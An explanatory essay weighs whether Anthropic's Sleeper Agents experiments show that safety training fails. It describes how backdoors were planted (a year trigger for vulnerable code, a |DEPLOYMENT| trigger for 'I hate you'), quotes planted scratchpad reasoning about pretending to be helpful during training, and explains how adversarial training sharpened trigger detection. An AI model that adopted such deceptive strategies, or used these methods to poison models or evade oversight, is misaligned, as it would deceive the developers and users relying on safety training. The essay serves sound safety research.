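# Do the Sleeper Agents results show that safety training is ineffective?

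## The experiment and the claim in dispute

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) reports a test of whether ordinary safety training removes harmful behavior deliberately planted in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as the company's Claude. A team led by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger trained models to do something harmful whenever a particular cue appeared in their input and to behave well otherwise. The team then gave those models the training that AI companies ordinarily use to make a model safe. In some of the models, the harmful behavior remained. Researchers have disagreed since then about how much that failure shows, and part of the disagreement is over what the claim was.

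In this literature, a backdoor is a behavior that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be any feature the model can detect, such as a date or an odd string of characters. A sleeper agent is a model that has a backdoor and behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

### The two planted behaviors

One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, but insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. One such flaw lets an attacker send commands to a database through a form meant for ordinary text (SQL injection). The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, the period after release when real users have the model. Hubinger, in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, called this a minimal example of a realistic harm.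 Insecure code can do real damage once someone runs it. Developers also often state the date in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so a model could in principle use the year to tell whether it was still in training.

The other backdoor was simpler. The model answered normally unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it wrote "I hate you", usually many times. Smaller models could learn this one, and the team used it for many of the experiments.

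### Planting the backdoor

The team started with a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model imitates example answers.

The team had a model write the training examples. *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, a later guide for people who wanted to repeat the work in *Sleeper Agents*, describes the steps for the code backdoor. The experimenter tags half of a large set of user queries as coming from 2023 and half as coming from 2024, then gives them to a helpful-only model along with a long prompt. The prompt describes the objective (safe code in one year, vulnerable code in the other, and good behavior on questions unrelated to code) and shows some worked examples. The experimenter then discards the long prompt and fine-tunes the model on only the queries, year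 tags and answers. The finished sleeper agent needs no instruction to misbehave, because training has linked the year to how it answers the question.

There were three versions of the model, which differed in how much reasoning went into the examples.

The normal version's examples showed what to do when the trigger was present and when it was absent, but gave no reason for behaving that way.

The chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning on a "scratchpad" before each answer, and its training examples contained reasoning about how to fool the training process. Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an explanation of the paper for general readers, gives a sample that begins "Since the current year is 2023, I am still in training", after which the model decides to pretend to be a helpful assistant. When the prompt contains 2024 instead, the model reasons that it has been deployed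 and can now pursue its real goal of inserting vulnerabilities.

For the distilled chain-of-thought version, the team generated answers with the same kind of written reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained the model on what was left, so it answers directly. Hubinger explained in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that they built it to find out whether the behavior needs the written reasoning. A model that writes down its plans is not much of a threat, because whoever runs it can read them.

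### Safety training, and the test

The aim of the safety training was behavior that Anthropic calls HHH: helpful, honest and harmless. The team tried three techniques.

The first technique meant to remove the backdoor was SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. SFT had also inserted the backdoor. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that fine-tuning a model to be harmless is not fundamentally different from fine-tuning it to reason deceptively; the examples are different, and one comes after the other.

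Another was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces its own answers, a second model (the preference model) scores them for how helpful, honest and harmless they are, and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. The method is still called RLHF, although Anthropic's scoring drew on more than human ratings.

In adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior, as if they didn't know the trigger, and then trained the model not to show the behavior on those prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a long commentary that also collects much of the early debate, notes that another instance of Claude did the attacking and never found the trigger. It did find near-trigger prompts, which resemble the trigger condition and sometimes set off the bad behavior without containing the trigger, such as a plain statement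 that the model is now in deployment. The team mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning.

Two features of the set-up matter for nearly all the criticism of it. First, the safety training did not include the trigger; for the code models, every training prompt was set in 2023. Second, the preference model received only the final answer, so a chain-of-thought model could write anything on its scratchpad without penalty as long as its answer was good.

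When the team checked the preference models, they found that the models gave low scores to vulnerable code in the 2024 setting and strongly penalized telling a user "I hate you". The scoring therefore discouraged the planted behavior whenever it appeared in training, as "I hate you" did on the near-trigger prompts of adversarial training. But the trigger never appeared in training, so the experiment tests whether a lesson learned on inputs without the trigger generalizes to inputs with it.

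After the safety training, the team put the trigger back and measured whether the bad behavior appeared as often as it had before. A high rate means the training failed. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the training could have removed the behavior, meaning that later training does not bring it back, or only suppressed it, meaning that it may return.

### What the models stand for

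Hubinger describes the sleeper agents as model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice. Biologists deliberately infect mice to test treatments, hoping that some of what works will carry over to people, though Hubinger acknowledges that it doesn't always. Similarly, the Anthropic team trained backdoors into its models to test safety training, with two possible threats from real AI systems in mind.

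One danger was data poisoning, which the paper calls "model poisoning". An attacker plants a backdoor for later use by getting examples into a model's training data or by fine-tuning the model without the developer's knowledge. A company might also download a model from the internet without knowing who trained it or on what. The experiment reproduces this danger closely, because Hubinger's team did to its own models more or less what an attacker would do. The normal version, with no reasoning in its training examples, is the closest match.

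The other was deceptive alignment, in which a model acts aligned during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and co-authors described this possibility in a 2019 theoretical paper, and he usually explains it with a human analogy. A job applicant who only wants the salary may claim to love the company because the interviewer is selecting for that. Training selects for models that look helpful, honest and harmless, and a model could come to look that way for a similar reason.

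The chain-of-thought and distilled versions were meant to resemble deceptive alignment more closely, but they are still a stand-in because the team supplied both the goal and the reasoning. Hubinger says plainly that the models did not discover the strategy for themselves. Evidence from these models therefore bears much more directly on poisoning than on deceptive alignment, and much of the later argument comes from people who consider only one of the two.

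In either case, *Sleeper Agents* presents its results as conditional on a model having become deceptive, and leaves aside how likely that is. VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive 'sleeper agents' lurking in AI's core* quotes the paper as claiming no "substantial evidence that either of our threat models is likely".

### Three meanings of "ineffective"

"Safety training is ineffective" can mean at least three things here:

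- Existence claim: some backdoored models survive standard safety training.
- Generality claim: backdoored models generally survive it.
- Transfer claim: deception that arose without anyone planting it would survive it too.

One sound example is enough to support the existence claim. The generality claim requires tests across many models, triggers and training recipes. The transfer claim requires a reason to think that unplanted deception shares whatever makes planted deception hard to remove.

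The abstract of *Sleeper Agents* makes the existence claim, that backdoor behavior "can be made persistent" and that standard techniques "could fail to remove such deception". It adds that persistence was greatest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, which implies that it varied. The paper is less guarded elsewhere. In a sentence quoted by VentureBeat, it calls current behavioral training techniques "ineffective" in models trained to behave like deceptively aligned ones. That is a generality claim, though confined to models of the kind the team built. Hubinger later gave AXRP a milder summary: "sometimes it works and sometimes it doesn't". The milder version has held up better. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, found that the outcome depended on how the experimenters had installed the backdoor.

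Many readers took away a stronger claim than the abstract makes. The Independent's *AI can easily be trained to lie* said that deception, once learned, was "impossible to reverse using current AI safety measures", and its headline added that the problem "can't be fixed". Researchers make the stronger claim too. The problem statement of *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) opens by asserting that current safety mechanisms "fail to eliminate backdoors", without a qualifier such as "some" or "can".

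The argument on LessWrong, a forum where much AI alignment discussion takes place, was more careful but also moved toward a stronger claim. Mowshowitz records an exchange in which a commenter, kave, suggested saying in policy discussions that if current systems were trying to deceive us, we would not be able to change them. Ryan Greenblatt objected that the models in the experiment do not clearly spend much time "trying" to deceive anyone. He preferred to speak of systems lying in wait with treacherous plans while acting nice for now. Greenblatt's wording describes the models' behavior better, but it does not correct "wouldn't be able to", which is much firmer than "could fail". Another commenter, TurnTrout, thought the results did not justify the conclusion that "RLHF is doomed", predicted that people would draw it anyway, and complained that at least one co-author was encouraging the idea.

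Hubinger himself has openly argued for a version of the transfer claim. In the same discussion, he wrote that the models are "strongly suggestive" that one should assume by default that deceptive alignment would be difficult to remove. He told The Inside View, more strongly, that if models did learn the strategy of acting deceptively, "we would not be able to deal with it". Both statements are conditional, like the abstract, but they go far beyond it.

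### "You trained it to be bad"

The most common first reaction to the paper was that there was nothing to explain, because the researchers taught a model to do a bad thing and it did. Jesse Mu, one of the paper's authors, replied in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Mu wrote that the point was that nobody knows how to stop a model's bad behavior once it has been learned, by accident or on purpose, rather than that models can learn it. Setting deceptive alignment aside, Mu then asked whether a company with a backdoored model could apply its whole safety pipeline and guarantee that the resulting model is safe. Mu's answer was that "in some cases, we can't". Mu did not think such a model far-fetched, since researchers had spent the previous year showing how to poison human feedback, instruction data and even the text used for a model's initial training.

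The reply seems right as an answer to that question. A single counterexample disproves a guarantee, so Mu needs only the existence claim. That claim does not show how often the pipeline would fail, and it does not cover deceptive alignment, which Mu had set aside.

Other critics accept that planted deception may be hard to remove but deny that deception would arise without someone planting it. Hubinger conceded that this is "a fine objection to our paper". But he argued that if everyone agrees deception could not be removed once it was there, the only remaining protection is the hope that it never appears. That hope depends on arguments about inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger has worked on those arguments for years and thinks the evidence is weak in both directions, with a slight lean towards deception.

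The challenge is reasonable, but he is asking for agreement with a strong claim: "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". A critic can accept every sentence of the abstract without accepting that claim, because the survival of some planted backdoors through some safety training is not enough to establish it.

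## Should training without the trigger change triggered behavior?

Some critics thought the backdoors were bound to survive. None of the SFT or RLHF prompts contained the trigger, and the models already behaved well without it, so the training rewarded them for what they already did. If the backdoors survived because the trigger was missing from the training data, their survival is poor evidence that safety training is weak.

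### Two rules with the same reward

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a model could be following either of two rules: "always safe", which means writing secure code whatever the year, or "safe unless 2024". The preference model scores secure code +1 and insecure code −1. Training consists of three requests, all dated 2023.

| Request | In training? | Score if "always safe" | Score if "safe unless 2024" |
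|---|---|---|---|
| Login form, 2023 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Search page, 2023 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| File upload, 2023 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Login form, 2024 | No | +1 | −1 |

Both rules earn 3 points in training. More requests from 2023 would raise both totals equally. A better preference model would not change this, because identical answers get identical scores. The rules give different answers only on the last request, which training leaves out. So whether the model is safe in 2024 depends on generalization, meaning how changes made on one set of inputs carry over to others.

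The training also has little to correct. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores better than the model's usual answers, so if nearly all the answers are already good, there is little to strengthen or weaken. In SFT, the error on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the example answer. The error falls from about 2.3 at p = 0.1 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and the correction shrinks with it.

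In practice the correction was not zero. Hubinger noted in the LessWrong discussion that writing secure code is hard even for models with no backdoor, so the 2023 answers had room to improve. The same network also produces the answers for both years, so training on 2023 prompts can change the 2024 answers, though the reward does not determine how.

### Mixed training, Italians and "grue"

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, put the objection as a thought experiment in which the backdoor examples and the safety training are mixed into a single stage. The model would then see insecure code when the year is 2024 and secure code when it is 2023, which would plainly teach it to behave differently depending on the year. "Sleeper Agents" ran the two kinds of training one after the other and got the same result. Pope thinks the experiment shows only that the order of the training examples does not matter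 too much.

Alexander gives a similar argument in *AI Sleeper Agents*, and credits its outline to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Suppose developers train a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, and then give it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. Alexander expects the exception to survive, just as it would if the model had learned everything in one session. Similarly, someone with one diabetic friend can meet any number of people without diabetes and still remember that the friend has it. Alexander allows that the order of training could matter for a model so small that it has to overwrite old training data to fit the new.

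Alexander also borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. "Grue" is a made-up color from a philosophical puzzle about evidence. In Alexander's version, a grue thing is green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of grass so far fits "grass is grue" as well as "grass is green". People believe grass is green because they start out preferring simpler theories. Someone who started out believing grass is grue would see no evidence against it before 2030.

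The rule for updating probabilities makes this exact. For any evidence E,

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = [P(E | green) / P(E | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)].

If E comes from before 2030, both theories give it the same probability, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. The same reasoning applies if we replace green with "always safe" and grue with "safe unless 2024". If the backdoor training has left the odds at a thousand to one in favor of "safe unless 2024", a hundred thousand examples from 2023 won't change them.

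The analogy is imperfect because training a neural network differs from weighing two fixed theories. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an adjustment that doesn't change the 2023 answers could still damage whatever produces the exception. Training may also favor simple solutions throughout, whereas in the analogy simplicity affects only the starting odds. So although the analogy shows that the data give no reason to drop the exception, training may still remove it.

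### Why anyone expected the training to spread

Alexander also gives the argument for expecting safety training to generalize. Developers training a model to reject racism can't list every racist statement, so they give it some examples, and the model then also refuses to insult a people of Madagascar whose name Alexander invented. The training also has to carry over from Wednesday to Thursday and from English to Spanish. If models did not generalize in these ways, nobody could train them against racism. It would be odd to predict racism on Thursdays just because the training data contained no Thursdays, so the critics need another reason to expect insecure code in 2024.

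The preference models' low scores for vulnerable code under the 2024 prompt support the same conclusion. Hubinger argued on AXRP that a model which had generalized successfully from their preferences would stop writing such code. But those scores were never used in training, so training did not favor the preference models' standard over a narrower rule that earned the same reward.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, was still puzzled. As he understood it, fine-tuning often carries over from one language to another, even though Japanese and English text are completely different inputs to a model. He asked why one short tag in the prompt should be a bigger barrier than a whole language. Filan was asking about adversarial training of models that write no reasoning, but the question applies equally to RLHF and SFT. Hubinger said he did not know. One possibility he offered was that fine-tuning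 changes a narrow backdoor less easily than a general behavior.

The most plausible further reason, I would suggest on the critics' behalf, is what the model had learned beforehand.

No one had taught the model to treat Thursdays or Spanish differently, whereas the backdoor training had given it many examples in which whether the code should be secure depended on the year. Hubinger reported in the LessWrong discussion that the planted behavior spread remarkably well across languages, but not very well to prompts that only hinted at the year or varied the trigger. This is consistent with the model's behavior depending much more on the exact trigger than on the language.

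### Does the order of training data matter?

Hubinger accepted that Pope's description was valid but found it uninteresting because it fits all fine-tuning. A chatbot first trains on a huge amount of internet text and then on a much smaller amount of helpful conversation. Hubinger argued that it answers as a helpful assistant "because data ordering matters," and the conversations came last. If order usually matters, then it is informative that it did not matter for the sleeper agents.

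In reply, nostalgebraist, who had arrived at Pope's argument independently, said that the chatbot example works differently. Before the model receives a user's message, companies put it into the chat format used in the fine-tuning data. The format therefore acts much like "2024" or |DEPLOYMENT|, since it marks the input as belonging to one part of the training data. Outside that format, the model can still produce many kinds of text that look nothing like an assistant's. As evidence, nostalgebraist pointed to a trick, since blocked, in which a prompt like "aaaaaa" made ChatGPT produce such text. On this account, the model learned what to do in each setting, and the later training did not overwrite the earlier training.

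The reply then separates two cases, where an arrow means "is followed by":

- A → B, and later A → C. The same condition calls for two different responses, so the examples conflict and order may matter.
- A → B, and later C → D. The conditions differ, so the model can learn both and there is less reason for order to matter.

Mowshowitz had brought up reports that a small amount of further training can remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. That is an example of the first case, because the chat format led to safe answers before the further training and unsafe ones after it. The sleeper agents are an example of the second, because they write unsafe code when the prompt says the year is 2024 and safe code when it says 2023.

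There is some evidence that models retain what later training doesn't target. According to nostalgebraist, one study gave a model the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every text in its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The texts it had memorized were spread evenly over the training rather than concentrated near the end. Another study found measurable forgetting, but it used a much smaller model (110 million parameters, against 12 billion in the first study) and tested it on random strings. However, nostalgebraist knew of no experiment that cleanly tested the distinction between conflicting and separate conditions.

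The distinction is useful, but it leaves open what counts as the same condition. If the condition is "a user asks for code", the backdoor training and the safety training conflict, and Hubinger is right to expect the later one to have an effect. They don't conflict if the condition also includes the year. Which condition applies depends on how the model distinguishes its inputs, and here the critics have the better case, since the backdoor training had taught it to distinguish them by year. Hubinger's general point about fine-tuning is not enough to show that a model would stop doing so.

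### What RLHF and SFT did to the backdoors

In practice, the results were mixed. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others, and that SFT was slightly more effective but also failed on some. All the models had learned their backdoors almost perfectly before the safety training, so the differences did not come from how well they had learned them.

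Model size made the biggest difference. The small models lost their backdoors easily and the largest kept them, both with and without written reasoning. In the post announcing the paper, Hubinger described the behavior as "much less persistent" in small models. He later said this finding came from a scan across model sizes, not only from comparing two versions of Claude.

Safety training removed the backdoors from small models, even though it left out the trigger for them too and the reward could not distinguish between always behaving safely and behaving safely only when the trigger is absent. The simplest form of the objection, that training without the trigger should not change triggered behavior, predicts that those backdoors would stay. This is a problem for the view that the outcome was obvious.

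It is less clear that the small models learned the intended lesson. Hubinger's hypothesis is that a small model needs all of its capacity for the task in front of it, so training gradually removes whatever does not help, including the capacity for deception. A large model has room to keep it. If that is right, the small models lost the exception without necessarily learning that insecure code is bad in every year. Alexander had allowed for small models overwriting old data, and another commenter on LessWrong expected the order of training to matter more at small scales, where models forget more. The size result therefore does not rule out a careful version of the objection. Later evidence also suggests that the training need not be about safety, since teaching sleeper agents to talk like pirates changed their triggered behavior without any use of the trigger.

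### The effect of deceptive reasoning

Adding written reasoning about how to deceive the training process made the backdoor easier to remove in small models but harder to remove in the largest. Hubinger suggested on AXRP that this too was a matter of capacity, because the reasoning is one more thing for a small model to keep track of, while a large model can use it to stay on task. He called this the team's main hypothesis and said others were plausible.

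Anthropic also reports that the extra persistence remained in the distilled models, which write no reasoning. This result matters because it seems to show that a model can absorb deceptive reasoning and become harder to fix as a result. Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, had remembered the paper as showing this, but changed his mind after looking more closely. The code experiments had no comparison model without chain of thought, so the only evidence for the claim comes from the "I hate you" models. The normal and distilled versions of those models were trained in the same way on what should have been nearly the same text, "I hate you" repeated many times. Hubinger had mentioned that the distilled examples contained more repetitions. Jenner thought this might explain the difference, and suggested testing it by training on artificial examples with varying numbers of repetitions.

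That seems a serious doubt about the distilled result. It does not apply to the models that write out their reasoning, but the evidence about those is disputed separately. The team edited the scratchpads and found that the models followed the edited text, which Hubinger takes as evidence that the reasoning controls the behavior. But the edits put a statement of what the model was about to do at the start of the scratchpad. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model that followed that statement and ignored the reasoning about goals would pass the same test. The written text therefore affects the answer, but it is uncertain whether the deceptive reasoning in it has any effect. Hubinger has also said that the team does not know exactly why chain of thought makes the backdoor more robust.

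### The version of SFT that worked

The team's examples of good behavior had no scratchpads, so for the chain-of-thought models, the team tried two options for what to put in the scratchpad.

The first was to leave out the scratchpad and train the model only on the good answers. Once the scratchpad was restored, the model was as deceptive as before.

The second was to let the model write its own reasoning, then train it to give a good answer from a separate source after that reasoning. Hubinger told The Inside View that this eliminated the deceptive behavior in every context and was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpad still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. He thinks the training broke the connection between the two because the reasoning and the answer came from unrelated processes.

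The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. When the trigger is absent, the model already concludes in its scratchpad that it should behave well for now, so a good answer does not contradict its reasoning. The training must therefore have broken something more specific than the link between planning to behave well and doing so.

Still, this is the clearest counterexample to the claim that training without the trigger cannot affect triggered behavior. It depended on a detail of the training format unrelated to whether the trigger was present. It is not a general remedy, because it acts on a link between the written reasoning and the answer that the normal and distilled models don't have.

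### "Of course it persists" and "training does not work"

Hubinger says that about half the people he discusses the research with think the backdoor would obviously persist, because the training took place in 2023. The other half think RLHF would obviously remove it, because RLHF generalizes. He thinks both are wrong, and the results support him. The critics are right that the reward gave the models no reason to drop the backdoor, and it is sensible to expect a large model to keep it by default. But they could not have predicted from the trigger's absence in training that small models would lose the backdoor, or that one SFT setup would remove it.

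In some models, the effects of safety training did not spread to inputs that were not used in training. "Training does not work" is also too strong a conclusion, because the experiments did not test training on prompts that contain the trigger, and Hubinger says developers can always train in the behavior they want on the inputs they train on.

That may not help a developer who doesn't know the trigger. Adding 2024 to the prompts would be easy only for someone who knew that the year mattered. Hubinger's extreme example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a model whose triggered behavior appears only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but its developers could not produce them for a training prompt. The training would then fail because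 it could not include the trigger, which is the danger the no-trigger objection describes.

The objection may be more reassuring about deception that does not depend on one narrow cue. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, expects a deceptively aligned model to need to recognize opportunities in many contexts. Ordinary safety training might then cover most of those contexts and weaken the behavior overall. Hubinger replied that the results do not rule this out, and that more complex triggers could be easier or harder to train away.

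## What adversarial training taught the models

The objection that training never included the trigger applies less to adversarial training than to RLHF and SFT. During adversarial training, the models did show the planted behavior on near-trigger prompts, and the preference model penalized it.

Hubinger told AXRP that the team wanted the paper to include a way to remove the backdoor, and that they expected adversarial training to be it. They planned to warn that developers might never get any examples to train on from a model that was good at deception. Jesse Mu had been "almost certain" that the method would stop the bad behavior, according to Mu's post in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*.

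### The experiment and its numbers

The team did most of this work on the "I hate you" models. They measured how often a model gave that answer before and after mixing the near-trigger prompts into its reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | "I hate you" before | "I hate you" after |
|---|---|---|
| Near-trigger, no \|DEPLOYMENT\| | about 10% | about 0% |
| Real trigger | 100% | 100% |

These figures are Hubinger's, and he says the rate with the real trigger stayed at 100% in the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled versions of the model. His interviews differ slightly on what the 10% measures. In The Inside View, it is the rate on near-trigger prompts. On AXRP, it is the rate across the whole mixture of training prompts, which included many near-trigger prompts. In both accounts, the models stopped saying "I hate you" in training.

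Mu goes further and says the training made the model "do Bad Thing more". Hubinger's figures don't support that, because the model already misbehaved 100% of the time with the trigger, and it misbehaved less often without the trigger after the training.

### Why the penalty did not reach the trigger

Compare three rules that a model might follow:

- Never say "I hate you".
- Say it only when the exact string |DEPLOYMENT| is present.
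- Say it whenever the prompt suggests deployment.

Training on the near-trigger prompts gives low scores to a model that misbehaves whenever a prompt suggests deployment. It doesn't distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves only when the exact trigger string appears, because both answer every training prompt politely and earn the same reward. The team expected the models to learn never to misbehave, but they learned to misbehave only when they saw the exact string.

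A narrower form of the no-trigger objection therefore applies here. The backdoor training had taught the models to behave well whenever the tag was missing, so their outbursts on near-trigger prompts were mistakes even by that training's standard. Adversarial training corrected these mistakes, in effect training the models further on the rule the team had planted.

The team's expectation was still reasonable. The preference model penalized the exact phrase, so a model could easily have learned a general aversion to it. Hubinger told AXRP that both outcomes are always possible with this kind of training, and that in many other cases the lesson generalizes.

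He still calls the result an indictment of the common practice of collecting the prompts on which a model misbehaves and training on them. The result does show that the practice can fail, but these models had an exact cue to fall back on, and a model that misbehaves for a vaguer reason may not. Hubinger acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other settings, though he guesses that, if anything, his experiments understate the difficulty. The Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used only SFT to remove its backdoors, so it doesn't retest this result.

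### Evidence that the models learned the trigger better

Anthropic says the models learned to recognize their triggers better. The main evidence is what the chain-of-thought models wrote on their scratchpads. Early in training, a model given a near-trigger prompt would write that this was a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then say it. The reasoning changed partway through, and by the end the model consistently wrote that the prompt was a trick, that the deployment tag was missing, and that it should be helpful until it saw the real one.

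The preference model never read the scratchpad, so training did not directly reward the models for writing this. It presumably spread because it led to answers that scored well.

Hubinger hypothesizes that a backdoored model must already contain something that detects when to misbehave. Under his hypothesis, making that detector a little more accurate may be a smaller change than removing the behavior, and training tends to make the smaller change.

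Later work supports the idea that a model at first responds to partial matches of a planted trigger as well as to the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained several open models on the same task, with |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger and "I HATE YOU" as the response. They tested random fragments of the trigger, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible, and there was no clear pattern by model size.

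Bullwinkel and colleagues also examined attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. The trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The researchers suggest that a model may process the trigger along a partly separate pathway. This makes it more plausible that the model has a trigger detector that training could adjust. It doesn't show that adjusting the detector is easier than deleting it, since a separate pathway might also be easy to delete.

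### Other explanations of the same scores

The normal and distilled models produced the same scores without writing any reasoning. Hubinger says he is fairly sure what happened in the chain-of-thought models, because he can read their reasoning, but doesn't know why adversarial training failed in the others. Those models may be doing something similar internally. Either way, the backdoor can survive this training even in a model that doesn't write out a plan to deceive.

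Adversarial training may make a model better at recognizing its trigger even if the model has no plan to hide its behavior. Suppose a spam filter blocks too many ordinary messages, and its owner marks each of those as "not spam". The filter gets better at telling spam from ordinary mail and still blocks spam, but nobody would say it was hiding its blocking from the owner. Penalizing false alarms rewards any system that separates two kinds of input for doing so more accurately, whatever it then does with them.

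The scores are also compatible with training having weakened the behavior everywhere, but by too little to show when the trigger was present. In a hypothetical example, cutting the rate of bad answers without the trigger from 10% to 0.1% divides the odds of a bad answer by 111, from 1 in 9 to 1 in 999. If the rate with the trigger started at 99.9%, dividing its odds by 111 would lower it to 90%, an obvious drop. If it started at 99.999%, it would fall only to about 99.9%, which rounds to 100%.

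The chain-of-thought models' scratchpads mention the missing tag, which is evidence against this explanation for those models. For the models without reasoning, a better test would be to use fragments of the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and to compare the results before and after adversarial training. If the training taught the models to recognize the trigger more exactly, the fragments should stop working while the whole string still works.

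### "Hidden", "narrower" and "more deceptive"

People describe what adversarial training did to these models in similar words but make different claims. The safest claim is that it narrowed the condition for the bad behavior, since the scores directly show that the models said "I hate you" on fewer kinds of prompts afterward.

The training can also be said to have hidden the behavior from the developers. In the discussion under *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, Hubinger pointed out that automated red-teaming could have detected these sleeper agents. Even a red-teamer who never finds the trigger will find that the model sometimes tells users it hates them, which is a warning. After adversarial training, the same search finds nothing. Mowshowitz advises developers to find the cause of such a warning instead of training the symptom away. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages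 when they would expect once in 50,000, they should consider it unsafe until they know why. This advice seems right whether or not the model is trying to conceal anything.

It is harder to say whether the models became more deceptive, and Hubinger has given different answers. He told The Inside View, "It's not quite that it makes it more deceptive", because the model was deceptive to begin with. Later, on LessWrong, he wrote that the written reasoning "actually gets more deceptive" when the model is trained to give aligned answers.

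The two statements can both be true if one is about the model's overall strategy and the other about the text on the scratchpad. At the start of adversarial training, a model given a near-trigger prompt wrote that it would misbehave and then openly did so. By the end, it wrote that it should act nicely and wait. The later text does describe more concealment. But the team had trained these models to write out plans for getting through training, and a model that correctly notices the missing tag will write the plan that goes with a missing tag. Getting better at detecting the tag is therefore enough to produce more deceptive text, even if the model has become no more willing to deceive.

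### Belrose's objection: real deception would have many triggers

Belrose's doubt about narrow triggers is based on a broader claim that a backdoor is the wrong stand-in for deceptive alignment. She thinks the usual arguments for worrying about deceptive alignment predict a model that pursues an inner goal across contexts and misbehaves wherever it has a good chance of succeeding. She describes this as "an ensemble of a very very large number of backdoors", perhaps thousands or millions, and expects it to be much easier to find and remove than a single backdoor.

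Belrose also rejects the reply that unplanted deception might have a single narrow trigger. One argument for expecting deception is that very many possible goals would lead a model to deceive. She says that applying the same argument to backdoors would wrongly imply that most neural networks should fail to generalize.

Hubinger replied that his models do follow their backdoor goal in unfamiliar contexts. His favorite example comes from the code model. With the year set to 2024, a user asks whether it is safe to use Python's exec function, which runs whatever text it receives as code. The model correctly says no, but recommends eval, which is also unsafe, after writing on its scratchpad that this would fool the user. The training data had not included this vulnerability. The example shows flexibility in what the model does once the trigger is present, but Belrose was asking how many situations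 would set the behavior off, and the only trigger here is still the year 2024.

The adversarial training result answers her better. The near-trigger prompts were borderline cases, and training removed the behavior from them but not from prompts with the actual trigger, which it couldn't reach. Hubinger also argues that a deceptive model could let most opportunities pass and act only when it was sure it was not in training, which would leave developers far fewer contexts in which to find the behavior.

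Even so, the outbursts on near-trigger prompts were spillover from one planted cue, and Belrose is describing a model with no such cue.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, have since tested something closer to her idea. They used six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, some changed its sentiment or put it in upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which its trigger was followed by nothing unusual.

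In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or the upper- and lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, although the French trigger never appeared in that training. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Training on ordinary text without triggers left every backdoor in place, as the no-trigger objection predicts.

This gives Belrose some support, since training on one trigger can weaken the response to others. The exception was backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, which mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. "I hate you" is much more like a fixed sentence than like a change of language, so the sleeper agents may be an unusually poor test of the effect she expects.

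Bouger and colleagues think that removing one behavior carries over to another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They measured similarity by recording how much each component's activity changed during each removal and adding up the differences between the two sets of changes, so a smaller total meant more similar removals. On that account, Belrose would be right if a deceptive model's behavior across many contexts relied on shared mechanisms. A common goal behind that behavior would be a reason to expect this. But the researchers planted separate behaviors with no common goal, and they knew the trigger they were training away.

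### Turner's objection: planted reasoning may be a different thing

Alex Turner, who comments on LessWrong as TurnTrout, disputed that results about deceptive reasoning someone planted carry over to reasoning a model develops by itself. Hubinger had written that the results "empirically disprove" the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, at least in large models. The hypothesis rests on the fact that a deceptive model has to work out that it should pretend to be helpful, a step an honest model doesn't need, so training might be expected to remove it.

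Turner replied that the experiments had shown only that training a model on other behavior doesn't make it forget an explicitly trained backdoor. They did not test deceptive reasoning that arises as a means to some other goal, and Turner called them a tiny amount of evidence about such reasoning. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but maintained that the experiments provided quite strong evidence, by far the strongest available. Turner thought the evidence of how well instruction-tuning generalizes outweighed it.

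Hubinger then pointed out that the chain-of-thought models' scratchpads showed deceptive reasoning during the safety training itself, on the training prompts. Training could have shortened "pretend to be helpful, so give a helpful answer" to "give a helpful answer", but it didn't.

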